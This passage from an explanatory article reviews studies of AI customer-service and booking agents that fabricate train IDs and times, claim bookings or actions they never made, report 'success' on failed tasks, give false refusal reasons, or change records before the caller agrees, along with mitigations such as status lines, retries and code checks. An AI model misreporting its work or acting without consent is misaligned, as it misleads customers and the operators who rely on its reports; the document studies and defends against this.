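
The judge rates each from 3 (no problem) down to 1 (a clear violation with material impact), and the lowest of the five ratings becomes the rating for the conversation. The faithfulness score converts these ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them. The table also shows task completion, the share of conversations that left the database exactly as expected:

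| System | Input to the model | Faithfulness | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Nova-3 | Transcript | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Whisper | Transcript | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Ink-whisper | Transcript | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-31B with Parakeet | Transcript | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with Scribe | Transcript | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Audio | 0.44 | 0.67 |
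| Gemma-4-26B with Cohere | Transcript | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Audio | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Ultravox-Realtime | Audio | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with Nova-3 | Transcript | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Audio | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | Audio | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Across all the systems, 43.5% of conversations received the lowest rating and only 24.4% had no fault. Most of these faults do not concern invented facts. The judge found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations, such as an agent changing a record before the caller had agreed to it. Such a violation alone could lead to a low rating, even if all the times and references in the conversation were right.

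GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best task completion but a faithfulness score of only 0.36, so an agent can often reach the right result and still make serious mistakes. The GPT-5.4 system's lead is partly misleading because the system finished only about two-thirds of its conversations, and an agent that stops early has less time to make a mistake. It often stopped because it fell silent after a short answer such as "Yes, that's correct".

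Two linguists labelled 63 conversations to test the judge. It agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.84 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The linguists first read explanations from three candidate judges, because faults in long transcripts were hard to find without help. This may have made their ratings more like the judge's.

Voice agents can also give a wrong detail after the language model has written the right one. The program that reads the reply aloud may drop a digit or swap a letter in a confirmation code. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore had a second model listen to the recordings. Depending on the system, it rated between 91.3% and 99.6% of turns as correctly spoken, and most of the errors were in codes, names and similar details. If a booking reference ended in 8P and the caller heard "8B", neither the conversation nor a comparison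 of the written reply with the database would reveal the mistake.

### Wrong inputs to tools

Researchers have measured how often agents use tools differently from what was expected, but those measurements rarely show whether the agent invented an input.

Baidya, Das and Gao (2025), in *The Behavior Gap*, compared language-model agents with human experts in task-oriented dialogues. On the most complex task, a GPT-4o-based agent's tool use had an F1 of only 0.139 when compared with the experts', where 1 would be a perfect match. The agent made too many tool calls, and often made calls that an expert would not have made. The difference between agents and experts grew with task complexity, and reducing it improved performance by 24.3% on average.

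An unnecessary search for Friday trains would lower the F1 score without misleading anyone, so an F1 of 0.139 does not mean that 86% of the calls contained invented inputs. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so the result is better evidence that complex tasks are harder than it is evidence of how current agents behave.

In the voice tests, many wrong inputs probably began with a transcription error. The systems that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of names, codes and other important details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others. Across the seven systems that use transcripts, the correlation between transcription accuracy and task completion was 0.93.

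Transcription was only part of the explanation. Two of the systems used the same transcription program, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of its tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. The language model's handling of the details must account for some of that difference. *EVA-Bench* has a category for inputs without a source, but its faithfulness score combines that category with four other faults, so the score can't be used to calculate how often systems invented days or train IDs.

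### Claims about actions that never happened

The last two columns of the table from Cao and colleagues cover agents whose statements did not match their tool calls. GPT-5 had this problem in 7% of airline conversations but misreported data in only 1%. Typically, it promised an action the customer had agreed to, then did not make the tool call. A model can therefore copy departure times reliably and still promise a passenger a booking that it never makes.

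Kimi-K2-Thinking omitted about 0.7 required actions per conversation, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the other two models. But its statements matched its actions in 96–97% of conversations, so it seldom claimed to have taken an action it had omitted.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied how failed conversations end, using a much larger set of 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support tasks. Eight models produced the conversations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The task failed in 1,730 of them.

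Advani used text patterns to search the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". If the message contained such a phrase and did not admit a problem, the conversation counted as a "false success". There were 616 of these, or 6.2% of all conversations:

| Domain | Conversations | Failed tasks | False successes among failures (%) | False successes among all conversations (%) |
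|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | about 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | about 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | about 0.4 |

The "false success" label covers more than false confirmations. Suppose a passenger asks for TR2716, and the agent books TR1408 and writes "Your booking has been confirmed". The patterns would label the conversation a false success because the final database is wrong and the message claims success, even though a booking exists. The same would happen if the agent booked the right train but forgot to cancel an old ticket. The method also misses false claims earlier in a conversation and leaves out 361 failures whose last message was ambiguous. The true rate of false confirmations could therefore be higher or lower than 6.2%.

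People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. The patterns seem to identify misleading endings fairly well, but they cannot distinguish a missing booking from a wrong one.

The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was about 30–35% for the two Claude models and 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. A model with a lower share could still mislead more customers if it failed more often.

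Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies. Advani found that in the false successes, this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated user in those tasks could also inspect the state of the system, which made false claims easier to discover. However, telecom was the only domain where the user could do this, and its tasks differed in other ways too.

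Advani also examined older agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so the label does not depend on the wording of a message. Of 1,879 failed runs with an entry, 75.8% were marked "success". This figure excludes 3,120 runs with no entry and two types of agent that reported success every time they finished. The result suggests that false reports do not come only from polite customer-service language, but it cannot be applied to train bookings.

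The same work gives a reason to be careful with any rate that comes from a language-model judge. Five models read 295 τ²-bench conversations to distinguish false successes from real ones. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

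A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the conversations they read would be false alarms. Cao and colleagues' judge had different instructions and checked individual statements, so it may have done better than these judges. But it could still have missed false claims, and the true rates would then be higher than those in their table.

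### Deployed services

Companies rarely publish error rates for their own assistants. The Airbnb test by Zhao and colleagues is an exception, but they did not count invented times or references.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a deployed assistant confirming a train booking it never made. A complaint on a consumer website is weak evidence, because even with a screenshot of the message "Your booking is confirmed", a reader cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the booking call, the payment failed later or somebody cancelled the ticket. The company's record of tool calls would settle the question, but customers cannot normally see it.

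The best-known legal case concerns a policy rather than a booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but according to another page of the website, the airline did not give the discount after travel. He bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused his application.

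Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all information on its website and that the passenger had no reason to trust one page more than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence of how often language models invent details.

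The reasoning could apply to a wrong departure time. If an assistant told a passenger that TR2716 leaves at 13:10 and they missed it because it left at 13:01, they could argue that they reasonably relied on the railway's statement. The result would depend on the country's law and the terms of the ticket, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. A false confirmation could cost more than the fare, since a passenger without a seat may have to buy a more expensive ticket on the day.

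## What happens when the lookup fails or finds nothing?

A search can return no trains, return the wrong kind of record, or fail. In each case, the model has no train record to copy, but the user still expects an ID and a time.

A user might want a Friday train from Cambridge that reaches Birmingham New Street by 12:00. In the illustrative timetable, the first Friday train to Birmingham arrives at 13:44, so no train matches the request.

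| What the search returns | Safe reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| No match | "I found no Friday train that arrives by 12:00. Shall I look for a later one?" | "TR9041 leaves at 09:01 and arrives at 11:44." |
| A hotel record | "That search brought up a hotel. Do you want me to look for trains again?" | "You're booked on the Ashley Hotel service at 09:01." |
| Server error | "I can't reach the timetable at the moment. Please try again shortly." | "No trains fit your request." |

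The last unsafe reply happens to be true, but the model has no evidence for it because the search never ran. With a later deadline, the same reply could make a passenger give up on a train that exists.

A failed booking call is harder to deal with than a failed search. If the call times out, the railway may have made the booking but the response got lost. The safe reply is that the outcome is unknown, and the application should check for an existing booking before it tries again.

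### Six small models and three prompts

*When the Database Fails* tests these three failures on DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5, in versions with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took the user's first message from test conversations in MultiWOZ and SGD and paired it with an artificial database response. They used 100 conversations from each dataset for each of four conditions: the three failures and a normal result. Every model replied under three prompts:

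- **Plain:** the database response with no special instruction.
- **Simple warning:** an instruction not to invent anything and to admit failures.
- **Recovery:** a step-by-step procedure with separate instructions for each kind of failure, and a ban on made-up venues, references and confirmation details.

The table shows the percentage of replies with invented details, averaged over the six models:

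| Failure | MultiWOZ, plain | MultiWOZ, recovery | SGD, plain | SGD, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of record | 47.8 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 17.0 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| No match | 34.3 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

With the plain prompt, the models invented details most often when the lookup returned records of the wrong kind, apparently because they used words from those records instead of detecting the mismatch. The recovery prompt reduced invention least when the lookup returned nothing, and with that prompt, empty results had the highest invention rate on both datasets.

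The paper's headline figures for MultiWOZ are lower, at 30.5% with the plain prompt and 15.3% with the recovery prompt. It describes them as rates on failures, but they match averages over all four conditions, including the normal results, where no model invented anything:

(47.8 + 39.7 + 34.3 + 0) / 4 ≈ 30.5

Counting only the failures, the average rate on MultiWOZ is 40.6% without the recovery prompt and 20.4% with it. On SGD, the averages are about 27.7% and 16.3%, compared with the published 20.9% and 12.2%, which include normal results. The recovery prompt still halves the rate on MultiWOZ, because leaving out the normal results raises both figures by the same factor.

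The same correction gives these rates for each model on MultiWOZ failures:

| Model | Plain (%) | Simple warning (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 28 | 8 |
| Gemma-2 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| Llama-3 | 38 | 25 | 22 |
| Mistral | 41 | 28 | 20 |
| Phi-3 | 59 | 41 | 47 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 38 | 29 | 18 |

Phi-3 did worse with the recovery procedure than with the simple warning. On SGD, it also did worse with the procedure than with no instruction. A longer prompt can therefore make results worse if a model doesn't follow it reliably, so developers need to test it on the model they intend to use.

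The reliability of these percentages depends on how the researchers counted. A program searched the replies for text patterns. A separate automatic check for explicit false confirmations found almost none, with at least 98.8% of replies passing for every model and prompt. But when nine people read 60 replies to failed searches, the majority judged that six made a false commitment. Four were among the 21 replies written with the plain prompt, two were among the 19 with the simple warning, and none were among the 20 with the recovery prompt. The annotators found more than the automatic check partly because they used a broader definition of a false commitment.

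For invented details in general, the patterns may instead overcount. People found no false commitments in the 19 replies to empty searches. If 26.3% of such replies contained an invented result, about five of the 19 should have had one, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. Unless the sample was unusual, the patterns probably flagged some harmless replies, which would make the true rates after an empty search lower than those in the table.

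The experiment also stops after a single reply, so it doesn't show what a model does if the user answers "Are you sure? Please check again."

### Failures that look like success

Larger models seem to handle a clear error message much better. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on requests for an exact value, such as an account balance or flight status. They forced the model to call a tool that returned either the status "error" or the status "ok" with no valid answer.

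They called a reply dishonest if it stated a value without a warning, or refused and gave a false reason, such as a privacy rule. The overall rate was 14.1%, but it varied greatly with the type of failure:

| What the tool returned | Equivalent for TR2716's departure time | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | status "error" | 0.0 |
| Hidden value | [REDACTED] | 45.3 |
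| Corrupted value | #Zx!! | 23.3 |
| Outdated information | last year's timetable | 18.6 |
| Missing field | a record with no departure time | 14.0 |
| Empty result | no record | 8.1 |
| Cut-off result | a record that ends before the time | 3.5 |

The 45.3% includes replies that repeat the placeholder, so it is not the rate of believable invented times. A passenger who read "TR2716 leaves at [REDACTED]" would know something had gone wrong. The contrast with the error messages is still striking and suggests that Gemini reported failures when the tool's response identified them as failures.

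In longer tasks, even clear errors lead to some invention. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tool calls fail in each run. There was usually another way to get the answer. The outcomes over 2,100 runs were:

| Model | Correct (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated answer (%) |
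|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it fabricates after a failure. None of these experiments used the largest models available at the end of 2026.

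The most dangerous fault was a result with part of the data missing, which led to a fabricated answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when permission was denied. In one run, a model received half of the rows in a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

The equivalent for trains would be a search that matches TR1408 and TR2716 but returns only TR1408. If the user wants the latest train that arrives by 16:15, the model will probably recommend TR1408. Comparing the reply with the search result would not reveal the mistake, because every detail would agree. The model couldn't be expected to notice it either, unless the result included the total number of matching trains. Some of the 38.3% may therefore be errors the models had little chance of avoiding.

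Kaynar and colleagues found that models invented answers less often when they kept retrying a failed call. When a lasting fault produced a visible error, models that repeated the call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. When data was incomplete or corrupted, the models mostly accepted the first result they received. Reasoning before acting seems to reduce fabrication, which rose by 8.3 percentage points when the models had to work without it.

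Sometimes the lookup never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts confident answers given without any successful tool call. In one set of runs, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for a small Llama-based model. The surrounding program caused much of this. The models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the program accepted the answer and stopped before running the call. For a train booking, that could mean showing the user "I booked TR2716" and discarding the request that would have booked it. A program that stops the model after each call and waits for the result would prevent this.

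### Satisfied users

A user who receives an invented answer may have no reason to complain. In *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong*, Shourya, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 566 artificial conversations around 26 situations. In the situation they call "hallucination fallback", a tool times out or returns nothing, and the agent makes up a plausible answer that the user accepts.

They then tested whether automatic evaluators could recognise bad conversations in which the user seemed happy. SPUR, an evaluator that estimates user satisfaction, caught at most 2% of them. Their own method, SCOPE, also assesses tool use and the agent's behaviour, and fails a conversation outright for some serious faults. It caught 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42% with GPT-4.1. A reward model, a network trained to score replies by human preference, caught 70% but misjudged more of the easy cases.

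These percentages also cover faults such as calling the wrong tool, so the detection rate for invented answers alone could be quite different. The language models that wrote the conversations also made up the tool results. The finding about SPUR still matters for a railway that judges its assistant by passenger ratings, since a passenger may give five stars after being told "Your seat is reserved" and learn only on the platform that no seat was booked.

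### Telling the model what to do

Developers often give the model no instructions for failed lookups. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts in nine frameworks for building agents, and none covered what the model should do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result.

Their remedy is to make the model write a status line before its answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including an empty result and unreadable text. They compared it with two other instructions, using the same 688 requests:

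| Instruction | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's result | 14.10 |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the result | 6.54 |
| Check the result, without the original instruction | 4.51 |
| The original instruction, plus the status line | 0.87 |

Sethi and colleagues think the status line works because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. It also helped, though less, when they added it to the standard prompts of three frameworks. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the three, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

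An application could also check for the line and hold back any reply without one. When a model wrote FAILED, the reply below it was an honest report more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, almost half of the replies were fabricated. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test doesn't show how often a model would wrongly write FAILED above a usable train record.

When a train search returns nothing, "no trains" may be the correct answer. A booking assistant would probably need a third status, such as NO_MATCH, to distinguish a successful search with no results from a failed one.

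Prompts can also improve through trial and error. Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, had one language model comment on each turn of a conversation and another use those comments to rewrite the prompt. They started with a MultiWOZ system based on GPT-4o mini and repeated the process eight times, keeping the version that did best with simulated users. The success rate rose from 42.0% to an average of 61.9%.

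A lookup can find nothing because the query was wrong. One of the comments describes a user who wanted to travel from Peterborough to Cambridge on Tuesday, but the system searched for Sunday and found nothing. A model should compare the query with what the user said before replying that there are no trains.

The final prompt tells the system to confirm a booking only after the booking software has done so, and adds "Do not hallucinate bookings." It also recommends relaxing conditions one at a time if nothing matches. A prompt produced by a competing method forbids the system from saying that there are no options if alternatives exist, which could push a model to invent an option. Lin and colleagues did not measure invented details separately, so the rise in success doesn't show whether either instruction reduced them.

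### Training on failures

Training data for agents mostly shows tool calls that work. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, inserted errors into such examples and had GPT-5 write a suitable recovery for each one, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. The loss they minimise has two parts:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

L_SFT is the usual loss over successful examples, L_rec is the same loss calculated only on the recovery steps, and λ sets how much those steps count. When a tool fails in use, the system also looks up the most similar case in a list of about 55 known failures and takes the action listed for it. After a temporary server error, it retries with increasing delays and gives up after three or four attempts, but it stops immediately if the login details are invalid.

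Vuddanti and colleagues compared PALADIN with the original models and with a critic, a second model that looked for errors after every tool call and chose a recovery from a prepared list. The table gives false claims of success as a percentage of tool failures, calculated from their scores:

| Model | Original | With critic | PALADIN | PALADIN without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 28 | 19 | 43 |
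| Gemma-3-12B | 71 | 27 | 17 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43 | 13 | 5 | 31 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40 | 19 | 11 | 27 |

PALADIN did best with all four models. But without its list of failures, it did worse than the critic, which needed no extra training of the main model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from supplying the right action when a failure occurs. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results, so its biases could have influenced the training and the test.

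In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) generated training tasks in which the tools work but the correct response is often a refusal. In a typical train task, a passenger might ask for a refund on a ticket that the database lists as non-refundable. A program checks that the IDs in each task exist and that the records justify the refusal.

GPT-5.4 attempted 15 such tasks eight times each, and smaller models trained on its successful attempts. On airline tasks, Qwen2.5-3B's average progress score rose from 0.26 to 0.37, where 1 means the agent met every requirement. The much larger Qwen3.5-35B improved only from 0.81 to 0.82. The test had only ten airline scenarios, and the automatic judge made mistakes. People checked ten airline runs on the generated tasks that it had marked as passes, and found only six correct. The scores also measure task progress rather than invented details,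 so they are weak evidence about fabrication.

### Handling the failure in ordinary code

The application receives the tool's result before the model does, so developers can handle many failures without the model. Gemini reported explicit errors honestly, and Sethi and colleagues suggest converting failures that look like successes into such errors, but they have not tested this. For a train search, a program could check that each record is a train, has a valid departure time, and matches the day and route in the query. It could also compare the number of records with the database's reported total. If a check failed, the program could retry the search or display a fixed message such as "The timetable is unavailable."

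Kaynar and colleagues combined code that checks the final answer with a second model that looks for problems in the steps before it. This reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.
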